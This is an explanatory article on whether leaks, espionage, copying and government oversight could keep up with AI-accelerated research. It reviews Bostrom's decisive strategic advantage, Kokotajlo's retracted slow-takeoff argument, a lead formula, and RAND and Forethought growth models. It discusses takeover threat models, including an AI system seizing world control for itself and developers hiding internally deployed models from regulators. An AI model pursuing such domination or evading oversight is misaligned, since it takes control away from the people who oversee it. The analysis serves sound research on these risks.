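# Whether leaks, espionage and oversight can keep pace with rapid AI progress, and what that means for decisive strategic advantage

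## The question and the ideas it rests on

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources so large that its holder could take over the world. Since at least 2014, writers on AI have argued about whether the first company or state to build very capable AI would gain one. No single actor did in earlier periods of fast technological change, partly because secrets got out. Employees talked, spies stole information, competitors copied what they could buy, and governments and rivals reacted before the leader got too far ahead. If AI took over much of the work of improving AI, whether these things still happened in time would depend largely on how fast they were compared with the leader's progress.

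If a developer's research runs 30 times faster than usual because its AI systems do most of the work, it makes a year's worth of progress in about twelve days. An employee who dislikes what the company is doing still takes as long as ever to decide to call a journalist. An intelligence service that needs six months to recruit someone inside gets its first documents after the equivalent of 15 years of research at the old pace, and a parliament that needs two years to pass a law passes it after the equivalent of 60. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the research organisation Forethought warns of a similar situation, in which the world would have to handle a run of hard problems far faster than its institutions can normally work.

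The example rests on the assumption that only research speeds up, but spies and regulators might have AI too. A stolen file can also carry 15 years of work about as easily as six months of it. So the same example can support quite different expectations about who ends up ahead.

### What counts as a decisive strategic advantage

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, who devoted the fifth chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to it. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the case for racing to build AI first, quotes his definition, under which an actor has such an advantage once its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The actor may be a company, a state, a coalition or, in the scenarios that worried Bostrom most, an AI system acting for itself. He cared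 about the idea because such an advantage could lead to a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

Being the richest or best-armed country falls well short of "complete" domination, and even the American monopoly on the atomic bomb after 1945 is a disputed case. In the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, one reader thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities while it alone had the bomb. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and factories to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few more cities was unlikely to defeat it.

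Bostrom also distinguished having a decisive strategic advantage from using it, so an actor that could take over the world has one even if it never tries. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay that looks for concrete routes to such a position, argues that a weapon its owner would never use hardly counts, and adds "plausible political will" to the definition. On that stricter test, an engineered disease that kills nearly everyone might give the advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy. The stricter test is useful for predicting what an actor will do, but Bostrom's definition works better for a question about leads, because the holder's intentions can change while the size of the lead stays the same.

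### Bostrom's argument from the speed of takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. It is fast if it takes days to months, and slow if it takes years. Bostrom used different categories, which *Superintelligence 6* summarises as minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. Some of the disagreement about takeoff speed is therefore only about labels, since a three-year takeoff is "moderate" for Bostrom and "slow" for most people writing after him.

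His argument compares the length of the takeoff with the usual gap between competing projects, which he took to be months or a few years, partly from a table of past technology races. Suppose the leader (the actor with the most advanced AI) is nine months ahead of the follower (its nearest rival). If takeoff lasts two weeks, the leader finishes more than eight months before the follower starts, and has the only superintelligence during that time. If takeoff lasts six years, the follower starts nine months after the leader, and their takeoffs overlap for more than five years. If takeoff lasts about a year, either outcome is possible. *The polarity problem draft* asks how likely it is that one AI ends up alone in control. It starts from the same comparison, between how quickly the first power-seeking AI gains power and the lag before the next one arrives.

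According to *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a two-week takeoff would give existing institutions effectively no time to slow or check the leading system. Leaks, spies and parliaments would therefore play almost no part, so a good deal depends on the reasons for expecting takeoff to be that quick.

Bostrom's reasoning uses a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

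In Bostrom's model, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power (the effort and skill going into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (how hard it is to improve). While humans do the work, optimization power grows slowly. At a point Bostrom calls "crossover", the AI begins to supply most of the effort, and optimization power then grows with the system's intelligence. If effort is proportional to intelligence, growth is exponential when recalcitrance stays constant and faster than exponential when it falls. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and improvement continues at a steady rate, with no explosion. Bostrom expected recalcitrance to stay low or drop, and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likelier than a slow one.

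Grace did not think the argument held, and her main doubt was about how close crossover is. She used Google as an example. If Google makes finding things on the internet 10% faster, and its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time and the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is very weak, and it would matter only if the company's products did most of the company's work. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* makes the more basic objection that Bostrom's arguments for a fast takeoff are circular and persuade only someone who already accepts the sort of thing they are meant to establish.

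The technology has also changed since 2014. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* notes that many people then imagined advanced AI as an explicitly written program, which could rewrite itself without lengthy training and so might go from human-level to strongly superintelligent in hours or weeks. Large language models do need lengthy training, and the essay extrapolates from them that this transition would take months to years. Several projects could be taking off at once in that time, so the essay considers a decisive advantage less likely. This conclusion depends on how developers build models today, and a different method would weaken it.

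### The gradual picture

The best-known alternative to Bostrom's picture is associated with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) reports hearing him say that the future will be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Kokotajlo argues that one project could still pull decisively ahead in such a world, but he also paraphrases the opposing view, which people base on Christiano's work. Its proponents hold that sudden jumps in technology are very rare and find it implausible that one project could out-invent everybody else combined. They expect continuous growth, with many projects contributing and trading or stealing each other's advances. As a result, they expect that other AIs will always be only slightly weaker than the best one, and that coalitions will form against whoever is in front.

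Even gradual change is very fast in this picture. At 10 to 100 times its original pace, a century of industrialisation would take one to ten years. Christiano's blog post *Hyperbolic growth* explains the basis for this expectation. By the estimates he uses, the doubling of world output that ended in the year 1000 took 1,000 years, the one that ended in 1900 took about 40, and the one that ended in 1975 took 15. Doublings then lengthened again to 20 years or more. The economy has sped up this much before, and it could do so again without any single inventor being responsible.

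Under Christiano's test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a much more abrupt change than Christiano does, but *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of their debate, notes that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

The test has a weakness because, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* observes, AI could improve steadily for years while making up too small a part of the economy to show in world output, and then dominate it all at once. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, avoids this problem by measuring takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. Davidson's kind of measure seems more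 useful for judging who gets ahead, because a leader's advantage would come from what its systems can do, whether or not they have affected economic statistics yet.

Christiano doubts there would be a single winner, partly because of scale. In Grace's reading group, he considered a project with a budget of a billion dollars. If it became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and at 10,000 times it would still account for only a modest fraction of world output. But he thought that if one kind of resource, such as the capacity to do AI research, suddenly became far more important than everything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. He considered this not too likely, and thought it would surprise people only if they had failed to see the change coming.

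The two sides are closer than the slogans suggest. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast change would probably give someone a decisive strategic advantage, especially if most of the world did not expect it. If change were slower, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* uses electricity to illustrate the usual pattern. Thomas Edison may have "won" electricity, since he got rich, but the balance of power stayed the same and every developed country ended up with electric light. It remains unclear what would happen if takeoff lasted a year or several, which would give the world some time to react, though perhaps not much.

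### Two ways to measure a lead

In that middle range, it matters a great deal whether "ahead" refers to progress or time. Two students are working through the same textbook at ten pages a day. One is on page 130 and the other is on page 100. The first student has a lead in progress of 30 pages and a lead in time of three days, because the second needs three days to reach page 130.

Now both start reading 60 pages a day. The gap is still 30 pages, but the second student covers it in half a day. If the second student instead stayed three days behind, the gap would grow to 180 pages.

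An AI developer's lead over a follower can be measured in time or in progress. Lead in time is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current position, and therefore how long the leader has to act while the follower still lacks its current capabilities. Lead in progress is how much the leader has that the follower lacks, measured in ideas, points on a capability test or years of progress at the ordinary pace. It indicates how much stronger the leader is during that time.

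Confusing a lead in time with a lead in progress produces wrong conclusions in both directions. If a spy gives a follower everything the leader knew six months ago, and the follower can use it at once, the leader stays six months ahead. At ordinary speed, that is half a year of progress, but for the developer running 30 times faster, it is 15 years. Conversely, a lead that looks large in ideas may take only a few weeks to close once the follower's research has sped up too.

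### How a lead shrinks

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from those who have it to those who do not, by any route. A leader can resist it by hoarding, which means keeping a discovery for its own use instead of publishing it or selling it in a form that others can copy. Kokotajlo lists leaks, spies and copyable products as the ways an innovation gets out. Governments and rivals can also act on the leader directly, which makes four routes by which others cut a lead:

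- Leaks by insiders. Employees pass on what they know, by changing jobs, by talking too freely or by going to the press on purpose.
- Espionage. A state or a competitor takes information against the leader's will, by breaking into its computers or recruiting someone who works there.
- Copying of what the leader sells or publishes. A competitor can read a paper, and a paying customer can study a product closely enough to build something like it.
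- Intervention by governments and rivals. They can regulate the leader, take it over, sabotage it or pool their resources against it.

As early as 2014, Christiano thought it significantly more likely that others would confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets by force than that the firm would start stealing the world's resources and get away with it. Unlike the other routes, intervention can hold the leader back as well as bring the follower forward. It usually depends on oversight, the means by which outsiders learn what a developer is doing and can stop it. Oversight comes from regulators, auditors, courts, legislatures, journalists and whistleblowers.

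Stolen or copied knowledge is rarely useful immediately. A follower may first need to train staff, buy equipment and repeat experiments to turn a blueprint into a working machine. This work is called absorption, and it can take longer than the theft.

AI is unusual in this respect because so much of its value is in a file. Training a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the system performs well, and the file stores the final weights. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model, so using it requires almost no absorption. Learning to build its successor requires more, because the weights do not include the methods, data and know-how that produced them. Models whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download are called open-weight models.

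A follower without the file can try distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. The follower questions the leader's model and trains its own to respond in the same way. This transfers part of the ability and requires only the kind of access that customers have, not a break-in.

The leader can prevent outsiders from distilling its model by not selling access to it. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. When only employees can use a model, regulators and journalists may not know it exists. An intruder might still steal its weights from the company's servers, and the people who work with it can still talk. The 30-fold acceleration would also happen during internal deployment, because a developer can use a model for its own research well before selling it to anyone.

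### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Nobody has yet observed a complete takeoff, so all the evidence on whether leaks, espionage and oversight would keep up is indirect. Formal models can show when a lead grows or shrinks, given how much the leader keeps to itself and how fast everyone is moving, but the values of those quantities have to come from elsewhere. Arguments about copying and institutions address the assumption that spies and parliaments will keep to their present speed, and can help identify what would have to change for them to move faster.

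Historical cases show how a secret went from discovery to copy, including the people and accidents involved, but there are few of them and each has its own explanation. Statistical studies cover many technologies or firms and so give typical delays, though only for research at an ordinary pace. Measurements of the gap between today's AI developers concern the right technology, but they mostly cover models that outsiders can test, so they would understate the lead of a developer that kept its best models to itself. The dated record of events at AI developers shows how long outsiders took to learn of an event and how long anyone took to act, and these times can be compared with the speed of research. Only war games and forecasts deal with accelerated AI research itself, and they record how people behave when they act it out or what they expect to happen.

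## Models of how a lead grows and shrinks

Leaks, spies and regulators would have their best chance in a slow takeoff. Even so, Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that such a takeoff had at least a 30% chance of giving a single AI project the ability to take over the world. He later found that his argument had confused a lead in progress with a lead in time.

### Kokotajlo's argument for a winner in a slow takeoff

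Kokotajlo first asked how far ahead a country would have needed to be in the industrial era to dominate everyone else. He imagined rating countries' ability to wage war with the Elo system used in chess, in which a player rated 400 points higher wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the whole world of 1910. He wrote that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, meaning roughly that one new ship could defeat all the old ones together. He also wrote that in a dogfight between planes built 30 years apart, the newer ones would keep winning until they ran out of ammunition. He concluded that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. He thought none had done so because several powers stayed close together and kept each other in check.

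In Christiano's slogan, change happens 10 to 100 times faster than in the industrial era. At that pace, 30 years of industrial-era change would take between 0.3 years (about four months) and 3 years, so a lead of that length should be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. A one-year lead falls within this range, and Kokotajlo thought a gap of that size between the best project and the second best was normal in technology.

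Whether a project could keep such a lead depends on how quickly its discoveries reach others. He claimed that leaks and successful spying would become only slightly more frequent while research became 10 to 100 times faster, because people, companies, governments and the internet would be much the same as before. AI tools might help spies, but they might also help those trying to stop them, and he was not especially confident about this part. As evidence that secrets can last for years, he noted that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed another four years to build a bomb. Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery to itself, but he thought a whole economy leaked much more than one AI project would.

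The leader also has to avoid selling anything that competitors could copy. DeepMind, an AI company, had never made a profit and was costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year, so Kokotajlo expected investors or a government to be able to support a leading project for about five years. This may be optimistic if the economy is booming. An investor who can afford the leading project one year may be relatively poor the next, and rivals that sell their products could outspend a leader that withholds its own. However, a company can sell its AI's answers without selling the design, which brings in money and reveals less to competitors.

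A project can lead the world without making most of the discoveries, because it can use public discoveries as well as its own secret ones. In Kokotajlo's set-up, the leader and its closest rival keep their discoveries secret, and everyone else publishes. Suppose, for illustration, that each year the leader makes 10 discoveries, the rival makes 8, and everyone else makes 100. After three years the leader can use 330 discoveries, more than anyone else, although it made fewer than a tenth of them. The rival can use 324. Kokotajlo added that a project with more discoveries should also make new ones faster, which would widen the gap further.

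In the scenario he sketched, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff, and the best of them starts a year ahead. About halfway through, leaks, spying and sales have cut the lead to six months, which he compared to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster than the old pace, six months would be like 5 to 50 years, so his figures imply an even faster takeoff than the slogan does.

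The other projects might unite and refuse to share their research with the leader. Kokotajlo doubted this would work as well as a trade embargo, because he thought AI progress came mostly from a few exceptional people talking face to face. He also pointed out that a successful coalition would itself be a project that might have the decisive advantage. His first objection is weaker if progress depends mainly on chips, energy and money, since governments have long experience of pooling those.

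### Why a lead in time shrinks by itself

In January 2021, Kokotajlo withdrew the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he kept the claims that faster progress shortens the lead needed for domination and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are reasonably common. He gave up the claim that a project starting takeoff with such a lead had a reasonable chance of keeping it for a few years. He had counted the leader's hoarded ideas and mistakenly treated the total as a measure of time.

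The discoveries example has the same problem. After three years the leader is six discoveries ahead, and its lead is still growing. But the rival gains 108 discoveries a year, nearly all from the public pool, so it will reach the leader's present total in about 20 days.

The review explains this with two identical cars accelerating along a motorway ramp, one starting three seconds after the other. Suppose each accelerates by 3 metres per second every second. When the second car starts, the first is 13.5 metres ahead. Once both are travelling at 30 metres per second, the first is 90 metres ahead. The distance has grown almost sevenfold, but the second car is still three seconds behind. AI projects would be like this if they all kept everything secret, because each would have to go through the whole acceleration on its own.

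Now suppose that 90% of the front car's acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally. The wind stands for public discoveries, which speed up everyone at once. If the cars are moving at 3 metres per second and are 9 metres apart, the second is three seconds behind. If the wind alone brought both up to 30 metres per second, they would still be 9 metres apart, but the second car would be only 0.3 seconds behind. The front car's engine adds some distance, but it would have to add 81 metres to restore the three-second lead.

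A lead in time therefore shrinks when general progress speeds up, even if nobody leaks or steals anything. According to *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, a project that makes only a small fraction of general progress would find it almost as hard to keep a three-year lead through a slow takeoff as to turn a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. Kokotajlo wrote that a leading company can lobby for regulations that keep competitors out, attracts talent and investment, and may collect more data as more people use its product. He thought these advantages might help, but would have to be very strong to make up for the shrinkage.

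One commenter thought the mistake changed only the timings, not the main claim. Kokotajlo thought it was more serious, and it brought him close to the opposite conclusion, at least for a takeoff spread across many projects. He still considered a decisive advantage probable if a single corporation did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He imagined the corporation taking over the American government through lobbying and activism, both made more effective by its technology, rather than fighting the United States. Christiano had agreed that a major country might get far enough ahead to win a war easily, but did not think a company could.

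Another problem with the original argument is that the power to dominate others might depend on a lead in progress rather than a lead in time. When a commenter raised this, Kokotajlo admitted that his model was "a bit janky" and said that a better one might work this way. It would also be simpler. If domination takes a lead of 30 years' worth of industrial-era progress, it takes that much at any speed, so a project that is one year's worth ahead today has to increase its lead thirtyfold. A faster pace does not do this by itself. The leader has to keep a large share of the new discoveries secret for long enough that they accumulate.

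### If research speeds up and spying does not

Another commenter on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* argued that secrets might pile up more easily than in the past. In earlier accelerations, the rest of society had time to speed up along with technology. AI research might speed up abruptly while leaking and spying lag behind, because much of that activity is social. If a company can keep a secret for as long as before but makes many more discoveries in that time, it ends up with many more secrets.

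Kokotajlo agreed, and said that this was roughly what he had meant in 2019. He now thought that unequal speed-up would "definitely be a factor", but he did not know whether it would be enough to overcome the automatic shrinkage. He predicted only that a decisive advantage is "probably" more likely this time than in the past, so it could still be unlikely. In 2025, he and Tom Davidson still disagreed about how much copying and spying would speed up.

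A short formula shows how the two effects combine. It is this reference's own illustration and does not come from Kokotajlo or the commenters:

lead in progress = s × p × D / r

- s is how many times faster than usual research runs.
- p is the share of frontier progress that the leader makes and hoards, beyond what its rival hoards.
- D is the ordinary delay, in years, before the rival has a discovery that the leader made.
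- r is how many times faster than usual leaking and copying run.

Each year, the frontier advances by s years of ordinary progress, and the leader adds a share p of this to its hoard. The rival obtains each secret after D / r years. The size of the hoard is the rate at which secrets enter it multiplied by how long they stay. Similarly, if 60 customers enter a shop every hour and each stays for half an hour, the shop has 30 customers inside at any time.

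Once the hoard has reached this size, the rival advances as fast as the leader, at s years of ordinary progress per year. Dividing the hoard's size by s gives the lead in time, p × D / r, which does not depend on the speed of research.

With an ordinary delay of one year, the formula gives these results:

| Research speed-up (s) | Copying speed-up (r) | Leader's extra hoarded share (p) | Lead in progress | Lead in time |
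|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 year | about 5 weeks |
| 30 | 30 | 0.1 | 0.1 year | about 1 day |
| 30 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 years | about 5 weeks |
| 100 | 1 | 0.3 | 30 years | about 16 weeks |

If research and copying both run 30 times faster, the leader's lead in progress stays as small as before, and the rival catches up in about a day. If copying stays at its old speed, the rival is still five weeks behind, but those five weeks now contain what used to be three years of progress. Only the last row reaches the 30 years that Kokotajlo thought would have been enough in the industrial era, and it requires both a very fast takeoff and a leader whose hoard exceeds its rival's by nearly a third of all progress.

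The lead shrinks automatically when research speeds up. A project that was five weeks ahead at the ordinary pace is only about a day ahead at 30 times the pace, because its old hoard is worth only a day of research. If copying remains slow, the leader refills its hoard over the next year and its lead climbs back to five weeks. If copying has sped up as much as research, the lead stays at a day. So Kokotajlo was right that the leader loses time, but whether it recovers depends on the commenter's point.

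The hoard takes D / r years to reach full size, and takeoff may end before then. If takeoff lasts T years and T is less than D / r, the leader has built up only s × p × T by the end. In the third row of the table, a six-month takeoff would give a lead of about 1.5 years of progress instead of 3.

Since s × T is all the progress made during takeoff, the lead in a short takeoff is the leader's share of that total. Suppose takeoff contains 30 years of progress, p is 0.1, and secrets take the ordinary one year to escape. If takeoff lasts three years, the leader ends up one year of progress ahead, because most of its early secrets have escaped by the end. If takeoff lasts one year, the leader ends up three years ahead. If it lasts a month, the leader is still only three years ahead, because almost nothing would have escaped before the end of a one-year takeoff either, but the rival then needs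 only about three days to catch up. Beyond a certain speed, a faster takeoff doesn't increase the leader's lead in progress, and it leaves the leader less time to use that lead.

The formula also assumes that discoveries leak one at a time. A single theft might transfer all of the leader's secret discoveries, in which case the lead drops to zero and starts growing again at s × p a year. With research at 30 times the usual pace and p at 0.1, one such theft every year would let the lead grow to three years of progress just before each theft, with an average of 1.5. The size of the lead then depends on how recently the last theft took place. If the rival needs three months to make use of what it stole, the leader accumulates another nine months' worth of secret progress in the meantime.

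At 30 times the usual pace, a six-month delay produces a 15-year lead only if p is 1, meaning the leader shares none of its progress and the rival makes no progress from any other source. If p is 0.1, the lead is 1.5 years.

The formula could understate the danger in two ways. First, it counts all progress in a single unit, whereas a commenter on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* expected different capabilities to advance in bursts, each starting when someone first makes headway on it. If so, a project slightly ahead overall could be overwhelmingly ahead in one capability with military uses. Second, the formula keeps p fixed. If a developer's secret models made its own research faster than its rival's, its share of progress would rise as its lead grew, and the lead might never level off.

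### RAND's model of two economies

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models feedback of this kind between a leading economy and a following one. Sytsma, an economist at the American policy research organisation RAND, wanted to know when an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task humans can) fades and when it reinforces itself. A "decisive economic advantage" is a lead that keeps widening while the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter. The term refers to income and does not imply that the leader could conquer anyone.

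The model tracks three gaps between the two economies. The technology gap is how much better the leader's AI is, the deployment gap is how much more widely the leader uses AI in production, and the hardware gap is how much more equipment the leader has for running AI. Versions where investment responds slowly add a gap in ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines. Together, these gaps determine the income gap. All of them are on a logarithmic scale, where zero means the two economies are equal.

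Leaving out the temporary head start that the leader receives at the beginning, and using a, b and c in place of Sytsma's symbols, the gaps change as follows:

- yearly change in technology gap = a × technology gap + β × deployment gap
- yearly change in deployment gap = b × deployment gap + ρ × technology gap − a penalty if deployment outruns hardware
- yearly change in hardware gap = c × hardware gap + μ × income gap

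The parameters a, b and c determine how each gap would change on its own, with a negative value meaning the gap closes. If a is −0.14, for example, the technology gap halves in about five years as knowledge spreads and the follower catches up. Leaks, espionage and imitation enter the model through a. A positive a means better AI speeds up AI research so much that the gap widens by itself.

The other parameters link the gaps. Developers learn from AI that is in use, so wider deployment improves the technology (β), and better technology encourages wider deployment (ρ). Higher income pays for more hardware (μ). If hardware is scarce, developers learn only from the AI that the economy can run.

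When hardware is plentiful, a lead fades only if a + b is negative and a × b is greater than β × ρ. The second condition means that the two gaps close on their own more strongly than they reinforce each other. In Sytsma's "scaling wall" case, a and b are both −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The lead fades because a × b is 0.0625 and β × ρ is only 0.005. In the "development flywheel" case, a and b are both −0.2, so either gap would halve in about three and a half years if the other did not reinforce it. But β and ρ are both 0.9, so β × ρ is 0.81 while a × b is only 0.04, and the lead grows without limit. The leader can therefore pull away even if its technology keeps leaking, as long as it learns from using AI faster than the leaks help the follower.

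Scarce hardware slows the leader's expansion, but it can also protect the lead. The leader earns more, buys more equipment, runs more AI, learns from it and earns more again, while the follower cannot afford to keep up. In the version with scarce hardware and fast investment, this loop makes the lead grow if β × μ is greater than a × (c + μ), even when a is negative. The follower could have a copy of the leader's technology and still fall behind because it cannot run enough of it.

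### How far the simulations can be trusted

Nobody knows the values of most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and each simulation covered 20 years. The conditions for the lead to fade held in 20% to 24% of them, depending on the head start and on how quickly investment responded. In 39% to 62%, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's. A longer head start made a 100-fold gap more common but hardly changed how often leads faded, because in the equations any lead keeps growing once the feedback is strong enough, and a bigger lead only reaches a 100-fold gap sooner.

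Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a 100-fold gap, *a* was positive in 1,942, meaning that better AI widened the technology gap by itself. The hardware loop accounted for another 80 and the development flywheel for 2. Sytsma's summary for general readers, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to a 100-fold gap of about 10 years when AI progress reinforces itself and about 14.5 years otherwise. Some of the self-reinforcing cases took only three years.

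None of these percentages is an estimate of how likely a decisive advantage is. Sytsma drew values of *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five in eight draws were expected to be positive. Since *b* was always negative, any positive *a* breaks the condition for a lead to fade. The range Sytsma chose therefore ensured that more than 60% of the simulations would show a growing lead.

The upper end of that range depends on an assumption about diffusion. Sytsma starts from estimates that AI software efficiency currently doubles about every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of roughly 1.4 a year. If automated research makes software progress four times as fast, the leader's growth rate rises by 4.2 a year. Sytsma then assumes that half of software progress matters for the quality of the technology, and that the leader keeps a quarter of its gain after diffusion, spillovers and imitation. This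 gives 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5.

The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that a quarter of the gain survives leaks and copying, and whether they keep pace depends almost entirely on that fraction. If only a twentieth survived, the same calculation would give about 0.1. Ordinary catch-up might then be enough to make *a* negative, although the lead could still grow through deployment or hardware. The calculation also gives a speed at which the gap widens, whereas the model multiplies *a* by the size of the gap. The two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. In the model, a smaller gap widens more slowly than the calculation implies, and a larger one widens faster.

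Sytsma also tested what would happen if the follower tried to stop the leader once the leader's income was five times the follower's. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its construction of infrastructure. At its strongest, it kept the gap from reaching 100-fold within 20 years in 93% of the cases without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 12% of the cases with it. "Ecosystem containment", which uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, did so in 19% and 1% of those cases, respectively.

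Acting earlier helped, and strong denial worked in about a quarter of the self-reinforcing cases if it began when the gap was small. But the simulated policies take effect as soon as the gap reaches the chosen size. A real government would first have to notice the gap, agree on what to do and enforce it, so the simulations probably overstate how well these policies would work.

Other omissions make the model too pessimistic about the follower's chances. It has only two economies, so third countries cannot form an alliance against the leader, sell the follower what it needs or pass on the leader's technology. It also holds a, b and c constant for all 20 years. Sytsma acknowledges that imitation might speed up when the gap is large, since there is more to gain from copying, and that if catch-up forces grew with the gap, the lead could level off at a very large but finite size. Sytsma also assumes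 that AI can replace human workers completely and that the leader keeps its AI under control.

A 100-fold income gap is also a lead measured in progress rather than time. Sytsma cites Kokotajlo's 2019 post but not Kokotajlo's correction to it. The model covers only the differences between the two economies, not their overall growth, so it does not show how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present income. That would take about 156 years if the follower's economy grew by 3% a year, but less than seven if it doubled every year.

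## Arguments over whether copying and spying would speed up too

Sytsma assumed that a leader keeps a quarter of its gains after leaks, theft and imitation. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Kokotajlo argued over how much a leader would keep, since AI might help people copy as much as it helps them invent.

### Davidson's case that copying would continue

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could end up producing nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone. He starts from growth that itself keeps getting faster. If AI and robots can do any job, an economy can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output. Most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth this much, as Davidson acknowledges. He represents the process with an equation in which Y0 is an economy's output at the start,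 t is the number of years since then, and k sets the strength of the feedback:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

An economy on this path has a growth rate of k times its current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. Suppose k is 0.01, and the leader starts with an output of 3 and the follower with 2. The leader then grows by 3% a year at first, and the follower by 2%.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's output divided by follower's |
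|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 3.3 | 2.25 |
| 30 | 30 | 5 | 6 |
| 33 | 300 | 5.9 | 51 |

The equation gives infinite output a few months after year 33, so it can only describe a period that ends when some resource runs out. Until then, the follower follows the same growth path as the leader and stays about 17 years behind, but those 17 years contain more and more growth. In a footnote to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson considers a leader with 50% more output, which puts it 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3%. If output eventually doubles every two years, 14 years contain seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large as the follower's.

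This works only if each economy grows by itself. Countries that trade grow together, so a United States with 25% of world output could not outgrow a trading bloc with the other 75%. Davidson concludes that the leader would first need more than half of world output. He thinks a country could plausibly reach that share, because Britain's rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the US would go from a quarter of the total to more than 70%. The US and its allies together already produce more than half.

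Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Followers can copy technology that the leader has to discover, which is how Japan and China grew so much faster than the US for parts of the twentieth century. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph showing how the results improved with more computation. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such models much easier to reproduce. He also considers it unrealistic to stop other countries from obtaining a single robot or phone to take apart.

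Davidson expects a lot of diffusion by default because AI would be most valuable in combination with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of these are outside the leading country. In his example, American companies compete to have their AI systems show German workers how to build new kinds of robots with existing German machines. If those robots build the next generation, it will also start out in Germany, and keeping the technology from the Germans will become very hard. American companies might instruct their AI not to help foreigners copy the technology, but Davidson leaves open whether this would work.

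To stop diffusion, the American government would have to forbid many sales that make the US richer. A company that sells a robot abroad considers its own profit, but not the harm to its country when foreign engineers learn from the robot. A ban would also send customers to Chinese competitors. Davidson can imagine a small group trying to stop diffusion after seizing power, if obedient AI ran the government and the economy for it. He can also imagine the US and its allies extending their existing controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries, or a bloc led by China doing something similar. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world with a concerted effort of this kind, but might never make one.

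A company is better coordinated than a country, so it would find it easier to turn down deals that give away its technology, but it would start much smaller. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital, such as factories and machines, at about $400 trillion. A company with $1 trillion of that capital and a nine-month lead in AI would have to double its holdings every month to overtake everyone else. He first estimated that a doubling would take about a year. In the comments he later found monthly doubling more plausible, but he also cut the starting capital to about $250 billion and the lead to about six months. Six monthly doublings of $250 billion make only $16 trillion, so the company's capital would have to double much faster still, and he would bet against the company.

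Even an enormous economy might not give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the US cannot dominate either country while it has nuclear weapons. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this, but still thought that such a large economic lead would probably eventually produce technology that could disarm nuclear-armed countries.

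### Copying at human speed

In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Kokotajlo disagreed with Davidson about how fast technology would spread. In his example, China's research and economy run 100 times faster than normal, and it exports an exciting new product. American engineers still have to take the product apart, figure out how it works and change their own factories. Kokotajlo expected this to take about as long as it does now, and wrote that "for practical purposes it might as well not be happening".

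Davidson saw no reason why copying should speed up less than inventing. An imitator does the same kind of design work as an inventor but starts with extra clues, such as a working product or a public demonstration. If AI makes design from scratch 100 times faster, it should speed up design from clues by as much. Goods would also reach other countries sooner in an economy growing 100 times faster.

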